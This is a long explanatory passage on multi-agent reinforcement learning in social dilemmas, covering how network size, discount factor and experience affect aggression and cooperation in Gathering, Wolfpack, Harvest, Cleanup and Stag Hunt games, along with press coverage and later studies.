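Willis and colleagues also measure how strong a dilemma is. If each player keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the others, the *self-interest level* is the largest s at which everyone prefers to cooperate. In version A, a player facing a cooperator gets 100 by cooperating and 130s + 40(1 − s) by attacking, so cooperating is better when s is below two thirds. The limit is the same against an attacker. For the orchard game with seven agents, they estimated a level between 0.29 and 0.33,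 so each agent had to give away roughly 70 percent of its reward.

Their third game turned out not to be a dilemma. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 split evenly among all five. Each kind grew back when someone ate it. Even a purely selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green. A green mushroom gives its eater only 0.4 at first, but eating it produces more green mushrooms for the other agents to eat, and the eater gets a share of those too. Agents that trained with all five players from the start never discovered this and ate almost only red, so they behaved like defectors, although a better learner with the same selfish goal would have cooperated.

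## What larger networks did in each game, and why

Leibo and colleagues changed the rules of the games in their first two 2017 experiments and the agents in the third. They varied the size of the neural network, the discount factor and the amount of stored experience each agent learned from. They compared behaviour across a range of apple regrowth times in Gathering and team bonuses in Wolfpack, again measuring defection by how often agents fired and how often wolves captured prey alone.

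The experiment drew on research in social psychology that has tried to explain why some people cooperate more than others in laboratory dilemmas. Psychologists have pointed to traits such as trust, mood, concern for others and attention to future consequences. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a deep Q-network has no variables that correspond directly to these traits. They wanted to see how far such simple learners could still model differences between people, and they modeled only the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberation.

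### More aggression in one game, more teamwork in the other

In Gathering, agents with the larger network fired more often than agents with the smaller one. Both kinds of agent fired more as apples became scarcer, and Leibo and colleagues write in their plain-language account that agents with the larger network were more aggressive however the scarcity was varied. In Wolfpack, both kinds hunted alone less often as the team bonus grew, and agents with the larger network did so less often than agents with the smaller one.

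The researchers present these results as curves. In the text, they do not give the two network sizes or any values from the curves, and the only size they mention is the default, two hidden layers of 32 units. The text therefore supports a claim about the direction of each effect, but not about how much firing rose for a given increase in units.

The other two settings had different effects:

| Change to the agent | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
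|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |

Each of these changes could be taken for an increase in capability. A larger network can represent more complicated policies, a higher discount factor makes an agent give more weight to distant rewards, and a larger store lets it learn from a longer record. Someone who had tested only the discount factor might have concluded that better agents defect more, or the opposite if they had tested only the store.

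### Which behaviour is harder to learn

Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to how hard the two behaviours in each game are. In Gathering, attacking is harder than collecting apples. An agent that only collects apples can head for the nearest one and mostly ignore its rival. An attacker has to work out where the rival is relative to its line of fire, which step or turn would line up a shot, and where the rival is likely to go next. The agents had to do this from a single image, which does not show which way a rival is moving. Leibo told Bloomberg that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intentions, according to *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, the Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral.

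In Wolfpack, cooperation is the harder behaviour. A lone hunter needs to respond only to the prey, but a wolf that hunts with a partner must also respond to the partner's position. Next to the prey, it should make the capture if the partner is close and wait if the partner is far away. A network with too few units may give the wolf's actions nearly the same values in both situations, and the wolf will then take the prey whenever it can.

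On this account, a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is more complicated, which is defection in one game and cooperation in the other. It does not make the agent more hostile or friendly in general. Because the two games can have the same type of payoffs, Leibo and colleagues conclude that researchers modelling a real dilemma must consider which behaviour is easier to learn, as well as what each outcome is worth.

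"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" adds that fully efficient peaceful play in Gathering can also require coordination, because when two players head for the same apple, one of them wastes a trip. A large enough network might therefore get better at peaceful play as well as at attacking, but the beam-use rate would not show the improvement in peaceful play.

### An example in which skill reverses the choice

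Some invented numbers show how skill alone could produce both results. Suppose that in Gathering each player normally collects 0.1 apples per step, and that an attack takes 10 steps during which the attacker collects nothing. The attack costs 1 apple. If it succeeds, the rival is away for 25 steps, and the attacker collects an extra 0.1 apples in each of them, or 2.5 in total. With a success rate of *p*, attacking pays when

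2.5 × *p* > 1

so the attacker has to succeed more than 40 percent of the time.

In Wolfpack, suppose a lone hunt takes 10 steps and always earns 1, an average of 0.1 per step. A joint attempt takes 15 steps and earns each wolf 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a success rate of *q*, hunting together pays when

2 × *q* / 15 > 0.1

so the joint hunt has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time.

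The next table compares two agents that differ only in skill.

| | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of an attack | 30% | 60% |
| Average net gain from an attack | −0.25 apples | +0.5 apples |
| Better choice in Gathering | Collect apples | Attack |
| Success rate of a joint hunt | 60% | 90% |
| Reward per step from joint hunting | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Better choice in Wolfpack | Hunt alone | Hunt together |

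Both agents are equally selfish and face the same rules and rewards. The more skilled agent attacks in Gathering and cooperates in Wolfpack because its skill lets it earn more reward that way.

When the more skilled agent attacks in Gathering, its rival loses an average of 1.5 apples, and the attacker gains the same amount from the rival's absence. The attacker also gives up 1 apple while aiming, so each attempt leaves the pair 1 apple worse off. In Wolfpack, by contrast, a successful joint hunt rewards both wolves.

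These thresholds depend on the rules of the game. If apples were more plentiful and the rival's absence added only 0.05 apples per step, an attack would have to succeed 80 percent of the time, and neither agent in the table would attack. In Wolfpack, the less skilled agent would need a team reward above 2.5 before hunting together yielded more than hunting alone, while the more skilled agent would need only about 1.67. This fits the Wolfpack curves, where a larger bonus reduced lone hunting at both network sizes but the larger network hunted alone less.

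A learning agent has to discover its success rate by trying, and the results affect how much more it tries. An agent that succeeds in 30 percent of its attacks loses apples on average, so it lowers its estimate of the value of firing and gets less practice. An agent that succeeds slightly more than 40 percent of the time gains from attacking and keeps practising. A small early difference in skill could therefore become a large difference in behaviour.

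### Patience and experience in the same example

Leibo and colleagues suggest that patient agents attack more in Gathering because the benefit of an attack comes only later, once the rival is gone. The example's invented numbers are consistent with this. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attack above has to succeed about 48 percent of the time to be worthwhile, a little more than without discounting. At 0.9, the 25 extra steps of collecting are worth only about half as much as the apples given up while aiming, so even an attack that never fails isn't worthwhile. In the most abundant settings, where the rival's absence brings no extra apples, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

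The paper doesn't explain the same effect in Wolfpack. In the example, at a discount factor of 0.99, hunting together is worth more than hunting alone if it succeeds more than 77 percent of the time. At 0.9, it is worth less even if it always succeeds, because the reward comes 5 steps later. Wolves with the higher discount factor should therefore hunt together more, but in the experiment they hunted together less.

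One possible reason is that a higher discount factor makes learning harder, because the value estimates then depend more on events further in the future, including what a partner that is still learning will do. Joint hunting depends on the partner much more than lone hunting does, so noisier estimates might harm it more. This is speculation, but if it is right, the discount factor affected how well the agents could learn as well as how much they valued future rewards.

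The researchers compared their default store of past experience with one ten times as large, which holds about 1,000 episodes of play. They argue that a larger store gives an agent more experience of the other agent's policy, which helps wolves learn to coordinate in Wolfpack. In Gathering, it helps agents to aim and to avoid being tagged, but the researchers think it helps avoidance more. If so, attacks succeed less often and may succeed too rarely to be worthwhile.

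A larger store, though, keeps each transition for longer without letting the agent play more, so the network trains on a mixture of recent and older play, including habits that the other agent has since dropped. Agents with the larger store may have attacked less because they were slower to adapt to their rivals' current behavior. Leibo and colleagues do not report how often agents escaped an attack, which would help to separate the two explanations.

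The researchers' explanations for the effects of network size and stored experience must also be consistent with each other. An attack succeeds only if the attacker lines up its shots and the rival fails to escape, and a larger network could improve both skills. Suppose an attacker lines up its shots in 60 percent of attempts and the rival escapes in 30 percent of those, so the attack succeeds 42 percent of the time, just enough to be worthwhile. If larger networks raise these figures to 80 and 40 percent, the success rate rises to 48 percent and attacking becomes more attractive. If they raise them to 80 and 60 percent, it falls to 32 percent and attacking is no longer worthwhile. Their account therefore requires extra units to improve aiming more than escaping, and extra experience to do the opposite. That could be true, but they don't report measurements of either skill.

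### Other possible causes

The learning-difficulty account is plausible and explains why network size had opposite effects in the two games. But the experiment did not test it directly, because the researchers measured how often agents fired, not how well they aimed. A higher beam-use rate could therefore mean that larger networks attacked much more often, or only that they fired more and hit less.

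The Gathering results where apples were most plentiful would be a good test of the explanation that larger networks attacked more because they aimed better. When removing a rival adds almost nothing to an agent's reward, attacking isn't worthwhile at any level of skill, so this explanation predicts little difference between the two network sizes. The statement that larger networks were more aggressive at every level of scarcity fits this prediction only if apples were never that plentiful in the comparison. If they sometimes were, something other than better aim must have increased the firing.

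Errors in the value estimates are one possible explanation. Firing a shot takes one step and has no direct penalty, so its true value will often be close to that of standing still or turning. Small errors then determine which action has the highest estimate, and networks of different sizes may make different errors. An agent could fire often for this reason without having learned to attack.

Learning speed is another possible explanation. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of how performance changes with size, reports that larger models in multi-agent games tend to learn more from the same amount of play. In the first Gathering experiment, when further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more. A larger network that learned faster would therefore fire more at any given point in training. The wolves also had to learn to catch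 the prey during training, and faster learners would have had more time left to learn to catch it together. If this explanation is right, smaller networks would catch up with longer training.

Learning rates can affect cooperation even among learners with identical abilities. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) examines learners that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and adjust their strategies step by step to increase their own payoffs. They usually end up defecting against each other. They could avoid this when the population included both fast and slow learners, even though every learner remained selfish and looked no further ahead than before. The result depends on differences within a population, so it does not explain what happens when two equally fast learners meet. It would matter when a large network plays a small one, since the two might differ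 in learning speed as well as capacity.

It is also unclear whether the smaller networks were unable to represent the harder policy or just unlikely to find it. Leibo and colleagues write that learning the harder behaviour requires a larger network, which could mean either. The distinction matters because in Yasir and colleagues' grid-world Stag Hunts, the problem was finding the policy, and a better order of training solved it.

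Several fairly simple experiments could distinguish these explanations:

- Give the agents a beam that aims itself. If aiming is what the larger network is better at, most of the difference in Gathering should disappear.
- Train the smaller networks until their behaviour stops changing, to see whether they catch up.
- Train a small network to copy the actions of a large one that attacks well. If the copy attacks well too, the small network had enough capacity and the difficulty was in learning by trial and error.
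- Record hits, escapes and time out of the game along with shots.

### Pairing large networks with small ones

Leibo and colleagues report no matches between a large network and a small one. Such matches would be informative because the harder skill in each game depends on the other player in a different way.

A joint hunt needs two competent wolves. Suppose it succeeds only if both wolves do their parts correctly. Two wolves that each do so 90 percent of the time succeed together 81 percent of the time, which is above the 75 percent threshold in the example. A wolf at 95 percent and one at 75 percent succeed together only 71 percent of the time, so the better wolf does best to hunt alone, even though it is more skilled than either wolf in the first pair. In Gathering, by contrast, an attacker needs no help from its rival, and its attacks are more profitable when the rival is bad at escaping.

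If the learning-difficulty account is right, a large network should defect more often against a small network than against another large one in Wolfpack, and probably in Gathering too. Greater capacity would then encourage cooperation in Wolfpack only if both wolves had large networks.

The closest available comparison is *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), which tested language models in a different kind of game. Models trained to reason at length before answering earned more than other models in the same group, because they contributed less to a common fund and still shared in its benefits. The paper compared models by how they reasoned, not by network size, so it is only loosely related to the 2017 comparison.

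### Replications and later work on network size

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the network-size comparison in either game. Training time is unlikely to be the reason, since HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, a public rebuild of a Gathering-style game, includes an agent that a user can retrain in a couple of minutes. Researchers have mostly used such games to study other questions.

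Some of this work confirms that agents learn to attack when they compete for food. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating very large numbers of agents, includes a gathering game in which agents can eat food or kill others to monopolise it. Trained agents rushed for the food at first but tried to kill each other when they came close. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses Gathering itself, but with language models writing the players' policies as programs. Neither study compares network sizes for the learners that Leibo and colleagues used.

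The closest thing to a replication is in an appendix to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), which studies a social dilemma where agents can punish each other. The researchers compared networks of 64 and 128 units to choose one for their main experiments. Cooperation varied much more between runs with the smaller network, both when agents could only punish and when they could also choose their partners. The researchers therefore used 128 units and did not study the effect of size further. Such variation can make comparisons of two sizes unreliable, because a few unusual runs with the smaller network could create an apparent difference or hide a real one.

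Researchers often choose the amount of stored experience in the same practical way. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, which uses a version of the common-pool game built on the public code, tunes this setting, trying values from 30,000 transitions upwards. In the 2017 experiment, storing more experience made agents less aggressive, so choosing the amount to improve learning may also change how aggressive the agents are.

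Research on other tasks supports one part of the account, that larger networks can play better. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago, two board games in which players try to complete a line, increases in a regular way with network size. One player's win in these games is the other's loss, so the result doesn't show how agents would use greater skill when they could also cooperate.

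Two network sizes are too few to establish a trend. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines single agents in two games whose levels change from one attempt to the next. Performance improved predictably with more computing power, but in Craftax, a survival game, the best network size did not rise steadily and was sometimes smaller when more computing power was available. If a similar irregularity occurred in Gathering, agents with a third network size might fire less than agents with the second.

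The arrangement of the units can matter more than their number. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports experiments with single agents that learn to reach goals. In a task with a simulated human body, doubling the depth from 4 layers to 8, with 256 units per layer, improved performance more than widening a 4-layer network to 2,048 units per layer. Using more samples in each training update helped more as networks became deeper. Leibo and colleagues varied a different setting, the size of the experience store, but this result shows that the effect of one setting can depend on another. The effect of network size in 2017 might therefore have been different with the larger store.

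*SACHI* (2026) introduces a method for agents that share information to solve a cooperative task, and compares versions with the same number of adjustable weights. Their performance still differed, so it depended on how a network processed information about the other agents. Versions with one and two layers of information-sharing reached similar scores on one task, while a third layer made performance worse. The researchers think that repeated averaging made the agents' internal representations of the situation too similar, so that each agent lost the information it needed to choose its own action. They also distinguish how fast a version learned from how well it performed in the end, a distinction the 2017 text does not make for its two network sizes.

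Researchers can also limit an agent's capacity without changing the number of units. *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* (2020) penalises policies for using too much information about the situation, which favours simpler behaviour. In a cooperative task with more than two agents, agents trained with a mild penalty learned quickly, and their results varied little between runs. The study also includes a competitive game and one that mixes teamwork with competition. A similar penalty in Gathering and Wolfpack could test the learning-difficulty account more directly than adding units does, because it limits how closely an agent's actions can depend on what its rival or partner is doing.

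None of these studies contradicts the 2017 result, but they make it harder to generalise from two sizes of a very small network, because later researchers found that depth, architecture and training settings can affect whether, and how much, extra capacity helps.

### How the press reported the result

In the 2017 paper's Gathering game, agents with both network sizes fired their lasers more as apples became scarcer. News reports that February often presented the Gathering result as a discovery about intelligence and aggression. HuffPost UK reported in *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* that more sophisticated networks became more aggressive. ScienceAlert wrote that "less intelligent" versions left their lasers unused and that aggression appeared only in more complex ones, which the paper does not support.

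Leibo and colleagues used the phrase "highly aggressive" for policies that agents learned where apples were scarce or tagged players stayed out of the game for a long time. The phrase described the effect of the environment, but headlines applied it to the AI. IFLScience later pointed out that the phrase probably goes back to that part of the study.

Apples grew back on a fixed timer, and the researchers compared agents that had trained under different regrowth times. The agents differed in aggression because they had learned different habits in training, not because they noticed a shortage during a game. Several reports also wrongly suggested that agents turned on each other as the apples ran out. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* described a peaceful start followed by more shooting as the pile of fruit shrank.

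Most outlets reported the Wolfpack result, sometimes after drawing a conclusion that it undermined. SiliconANGLE wrote in *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) that a smarter AI was more likely to be aggressive, then explained that more complex agents were more cooperative in Wolfpack. TechCentral called the Gathering result chilling, then gave the researchers' explanation about aiming and coordination. Engadget gave the same explanation and stressed that behaviour depends on the rules of the game.

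In *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, published in Fortune, Morris (2017) concluded that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another" and would presumably treat humans the same way. The agents did have no reason to avoid tagging a rival except the apples they would miss, but the same was true of the small networks, which fired less, and of agents in abundant settings, which learned not to attack. The experiment did not reward any of the agents for sparing others, so it could not show whether greater capacity weakens concern for them.

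Leibo and colleagues described the number of hidden units as "cognitive capacity", which a journalist could reasonably take to mean intelligence. Their plain-language account was more cautious, and said that a greater capacity for complex strategies may lead to more cooperation or less, depending on the situation.

Mike Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, argued that we learn nothing from the experiment, because an AI will naturally shoot when the game allows it and shooting helps it win. If people don't want AI agents to shoot, he wrote, they shouldn't give them guns. This is a good answer to anyone who was shocked that the agents fired at all. But it doesn't explain why the larger and smaller networks behaved differently with the same beam and the same rewards, or why the result was the opposite in Wolfpack.

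## Later games of shared resources and joint hunting

In Gathering, agents can eat as fast as they like without reducing the later supply of apples, and in Wolfpack a wolf that hunts alone still earns a reward. Later games each removed one of these features, and some had as many as twelve players. The agents in a group usually had networks of the same size, so capability here means the skill agents gain during training.

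### Harvest and Cleanup

Perolat and colleagues built the game that later researchers call Harvest. An apple is again worth 1, but how fast it grows back depends on how many other apples are within two squares. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 percent chance of regrowing an apple if more than four are nearby, 5 percent if three or four are, 1 percent if one or two are, and zero if none are. A patch that the players have stripped therefore stays bare until the episode ends. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 25 steps.

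Suppose that leaving an apple in a thin patch leads to three extra apples later. A lone player gives up one apple and gains three. If twelve players share the regrowth equally, the one who held back gains only a quarter of an apple, and someone else may well eat the apple it left. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that in a two-player version, each player earned about 0.3 per step when both held back, and about 0.06 when both stripped the patches and stunned each other.

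Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced alongside their own version of Harvest, requires some agents to do unrewarded work instead of the restraint that Harvest requires. Apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map and slows their growth. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow. Cleaning the river earns no reward, and an agent at the river is too far away to pick apples, so each agent does best if another one cleans.

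### How better harvesting lowered the group's return

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map. Its return rose steadily, and it came close to the best possible policy, which leaves enough apples for the patch to recover. An agent using the same deep Q-network method as in Gathering could therefore learn restraint when it received all the benefit.

They then trained twelve independent learners together on a larger map. Because one agent's reward says little about the state of the group, they tracked four measures:

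| Measure | What it records | Examples with 12 agents and 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents per step | 3 if the group collects 3,000 apples |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | 1 if all earn the same, 1/12 if one agent earns everything |
| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect their apples | About 500 with steady harvesting, about 250 if steady harvesting strips the map by step 500 |
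| Peace | Average number of agents in the game | 12 if nobody is ever tagged |

Training went through three stages, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. For roughly the first 900 episodes, agents wandered and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches of apples. They also stopped firing because it brought them no reward, so peace rose.

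By about episode 900, the agents had become so good at collecting apples that the patches could no longer recover. At the worst point, the map had no apples left about halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as when the agents moved at random.

Efficiency began to recover around episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to tag each other, not because they had learned restraint. At first they tagged only when apples were very scarce, and later they did so when there were more apples. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their original levels. With some agents always out of the game, fewer were eating at any one time. When the researchers disabled the tagging beam, the final policies were much less sustainable.

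Tagging therefore helped the group in Harvest, whereas in Gathering it only reduced the number of apples the pair collected. The beam-use rate would be a poor measure of defection in Harvest, since the most peaceful groups destroyed their food supply. But in an experiment where some of the twelve agents could tag and others could not, the group earned most with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers however many of each there were, so if each agent could choose, all twelve would tag and the group would earn less than it could have.

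Agents could also use tagging to protect a territory. When only one of the twelve agents had a beam, it learned to keep the others out of a small part of the map. It harvested sustainably there and earned more than the others, who stripped most of the rest of the map. On maps where walls made territories easier to defend, rewards became more unequal, because the first agent to learn how to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples behind it. *SocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, includes a version in which each room has two entrances, so two agents must cooperate to guard it.

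Perolat and colleagues also mixed agents with different network sizes in one game, which the 2017 experiments with Gathering and Wolfpack did not do. The small networks had a single hidden layer of five units, and the large ones had two layers of 32. The team plotted the reward each kind of agent received as the mix changed, but presented the plot as an example of the method and drew no conclusion about capacity.

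### Does the decline appear in other studies?

Two later studies found the same rise and fall. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten independent deep Q-learners in Harvest. Their average return peaked near 67 apples early in training and then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, roughly as expected if agents went from harvesting throughout the episode to stripping the map halfway through. Wu and Silva do not report the later recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw, even though these agents could also remove each other from play. Fighting may relieve the pressure on the apples only under particular conditions, such as a long enough removal or enough training.

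The other study, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), compared several kinds of learners in Harvest, mainly in pairs. The combined return of a selfish pair rose quickly, peaked and then dropped, ending at 0.49 apples per step. Pairs trained with the researchers' own method improved slowly but never declined, and ended at 0.72, about as high as the other pairs' peaks. The selfish agents had therefore learned to play in a way that earned the pair nearly the best return in the study, but they stopped playing that way with further training.

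Selfishness does not seem to be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues also trained pairs in which each agent received the average of the two agents' rewards, so neither could gain at the other's expense. These pairs also peaked and then declined, ending at 0.58. An agent with that reward has no incentive to overharvest, but it can still fail to learn that eating an apple now leaves several fewer apples hundreds of steps later. The comparison in Harvest used a single random seed for every method, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance.

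In Harvest, agents learn early to walk to the nearest apple because doing so is rewarded at once. Leaving an apple is harder to learn because the benefit comes later, is spread over many steps, and in a group goes mostly to others. As in the learning-difficulty explanation for Gathering and Wolfpack, the outcome depends on which behaviour is easier to learn. But in Harvest the easier behaviour, eating, becomes harmful only once agents are good at it. A study that compared agents early in training with agents a little later could therefore find that skill helps the group, while a longer study could find the reverse.

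### Changing the motives

If more skill at harvesting makes the group worse off, another option is to change what the agents are rewarded for. Hughes and colleagues took an idea from behavioural economics called inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the original model, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, player i in a group of N players has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

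where rᵢ is the player's own reward and each sum runs over all the other players j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead, and α sets how much the player minds that. The second adds up how far the player is ahead of others, weighted by β. Hughes and colleagues compare the two parts to envy and guilt. Since agents rarely eat at exactly the same moment, they applied the formula to a running total of each agent's recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade.

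Their version of Harvest had five players and replaced the removal beam with a fine that takes 1 from the reward of the agent who fires it and 50 from the target's. Suppose one agent has collected 10 apples and the other four have 2 each, with α at 5 and β at 0.05, the values that gave the researchers their strongest results. Each of the four has a utility of 2 − 5/4 × 8 = −8. The leader loses only 0.4 to guilt and has a utility of 9.6. If one of the four fines the leader, its own reward drops to 1 and the leader's to −40, but its utility rises from −8 to about −3.3. If it were purely selfish, its utility would equal its reward and would fall from 2 to 1.

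Ordinary selfish learners failed to reach good outcomes for the group in both games. Which motive helped depended on the game:

- In Cleanup, guilt helped and envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned large amounts of waste consistently, and the group's return was high. An agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since cleaning produces apples for them. But most of the group had to be guilty for this to work, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.
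- In Harvest, guilt helped only a little and envy helped a lot. A single envious agent among five was enough, because it fined the others for overharvesting. The fines were expensive, however. Each one destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provide, and the group lost much of what it gained from the healthier supply.

The agents with the new motives did not have larger networks or a better learning algorithm than the selfish ones, so greater skill does not explain the difference. But the motives also made the game easier to learn. Overharvesting harms a selfish agent only much later, whereas guilt or a fine follows almost immediately. To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest, and the benefits disappeared, which suggests that the penalty had to come at about the time of the harm.

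Inequity aversion has done less well in other studies. In Wei and colleagues' two-player Harvest, inequity-averse agents peaked and then declined, as selfish agents did, and ended lowest of all, at 0.43 apples per step. Both selfish and inequity-averse learners also did poorly in the four-player Harvest of *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), where two agents start closer to the apples than the others. This is possibly because envy improves Harvest only if some agent learns to fine others at the right moments. Two agents that strip the map of apples at the same speed also have nothing to envy. The selfish pair in Wei and colleagues' study did this and scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality.

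Wei and colleagues' own method combines concern for the other agent's reward with concern for fairness:

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

"Own" and "other" are the two agents' future returns, a is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted average. Lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. With a and ρ both at 0.5, for example, returns of 2 and 2 give a utility of 2, while returns of 4 and 0 give only 1. The successful pairs in Harvest had a = 0.3, so they weighted the other agent's return more than their own.

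In Harvest, concern for the other agent accounted for most of the improvement. For pairs, the decline in returns shrank as the parameter *a* fell, and eventually disappeared. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference, and even an extreme setting of −10 did not fully remove the decline. The good result for pairs therefore doesn't show that the method would prevent overharvesting in a larger group.

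Wu and Silva's study used reputation instead of fairness. Each agent rated the agents it could see, and lowered its rating of any that took one of the last two apples in view or fired at an agent in good standing. At each step, an agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was added to its reward. With this addition, the same kind of learner collected more than 110 apples per agent, over twice as many as without it. The incentive was strong, since a single step with a perfect reputation earned as much reward as an apple. The researchers also fixed the rules for what counted as bad behaviour, so the agents did not have to learn for themselves that stripping a patch does harm.

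### Why selfish learners may not hunt the stag

In Harvest and Cleanup, an agent can gain by letting others make the sacrifices that cooperation requires. In a Stag Hunt, an agent can't gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, and both players get their highest reward by hunting together. Even skilled selfish learners may still end up avoiding the hunt, because hunting is risky unless an agent is sure its partner will join.

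In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied the risk of hunting alone and a way to overcome it. In their basic game, each player hunts or forages. If both hunt, each gets h. A player who hunts alone gets g, which may be negative because the stag can gore a lone hunter. A forager gets c if the other player hunts and m if both forage. The payoffs satisfy h > c ≥ m > g.

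Let p be the probability that the partner hunts. Hunting yields p × h + (1 − p) × g on average, and foraging yields p × c + (1 − p) × m. Hunting is better when p is above the threshold

p* = (m − g) / [(h − c) + (m − g)]

The numerator is what a hunter loses if the partner forages, and h − c is what it gains if the partner hunts. If both players first expect the other to hunt with a probability above p*, both hunt, and seeing each other hunt makes them more confident. If both start below p*, both forage and become more pessimistic. When p* is above one half, economists call foraging *risk dominant*, because it is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage.

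Peysakhovich and Lerer then made agents prosocial by giving weight w to the partner's reward and 1 − w to their own. At w = 0.5, the agent counts both rewards equally. The threshold becomes

p* = [(m − g) − w(c − g)] / [(h − c) + (m − g)]

which is lower. A prosocial agent minds if its partner gets gored, so it has a further reason not to leave the partner hunting alone. In their first experiment, joint hunting was worth 2 and foraging was always worth 1, while the researchers varied the payoff for hunting alone. The thresholds for three possible values are:

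| Payoff for hunting alone (g) | Threshold for a selfish agent | Threshold for a prosocial agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| −2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| −8 | 90% | 45% |

The three rows differ only in the penalty for a failed hunt. The reward for joint hunting is always twice the reward for foraging. An agent that initially assigns equal probability to its partner hunting or foraging should forage in the last two rows if it is selfish, but hunt in all three if it is prosocial.

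In the experiments, pairs of selfish learners did worse as the penalty for hunting alone grew, and prosocial pairs hunted together more often. Making only one agent prosocial worked almost as well as changing both, because a selfish agent that keeps meeting a hunter soon learns to hunt too. Even someone who cares only about their own agent's reward may therefore do better by making it prosocial.

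Hunting in this basic game takes a single action, with no aiming or tracking of prey, so difficulty in learning to hunt can't explain the failures, and a larger network would not make hunting easier. Once the partner mostly forages, foraging is the best response, and a more skilled selfish learner may find it sooner. In Yasir and colleagues' grid-world Stag Hunts, by contrast, the risk was small and agents failed mainly because the hunt was hard to learn. Greater skill could solve that problem, but it would not by itself make a partner more trustworthy.

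### When one prosocial agent is not enough

With more than two players, the effect of a single prosocial agent depended on who interacted with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents in a star-shaped network, where four played only with the one in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt. When every agent played with every other, one prosocial agent had little effect.

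They also tried a "weak-link" game, in which five players each choose how much effort to put into a project, and the lowest effort determines its success. Everyone does best if all five make the maximum effort, but anyone who works harder than the least active player wastes the extra effort. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and success brought a large reward.

When agents have to move around, they must again learn how to hunt. In one game on a 5-by-5 grid, two agents could pick plants for 1 point each or step onto a stag together for 5 points each, but an agent that met the stag alone lost points. The stag moved towards the nearest agent. Making only one agent prosocial helped little. During random early play, the agent being chased usually met the stag before its partner arrived, so it learned to stay away, even if it was the prosocial one. When both agents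 were prosocial, the partner also had a reason to come and help. In a variant where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt, because two agents moving at random would hardly ever reach it at the same time.

A plant game on the same grid also rewarded cooperation more than the safe choice, but cooperation was easier to learn because agents were much more likely to find it by chance. (Peysakhovich and Lerer call this game Harvest too, but its rules are different.) A young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, and a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Random movement often led agents to mature plants, so they soon discovered the benefit of waiting. If one agent waited, the other could easily learn to wait too, and a single prosocial agent was often enough for both to cooperate.

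### Agents that stop recalculating

Agents can also become more reliable partners by sticking to a plan. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, using a Stag Hunt on a 20-by-20 grid. An agent could catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, or share a larger reward for a stag if enough agents reached it together. Each agent could make only one catch per episode.

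"Rational" agents watched how the others moved, estimated which prey each was after, simulated possible futures and picked the target with the highest expected reward, repeating this at every step. "Willed" agents headed for a fixed target and ignored any later change in costs and benefits. Neither type learned from reward, so capability here means how much planning an agent does, rather than the size of its network or its skill after training.

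When each hunter's share of a stag was 5, the effect of adding agents committed to hunting stags depended on how many hunters a stag required. When two were enough, rational agents already coordinated well, and committed agents lowered the group's payoff. With three or four, a few committed agents raised the payoff, but too many lowered it. With five or six, the payoff rose with every committed agent. With seven or more, a few committed agents made no difference, and the payoff rose only when there were more of them.

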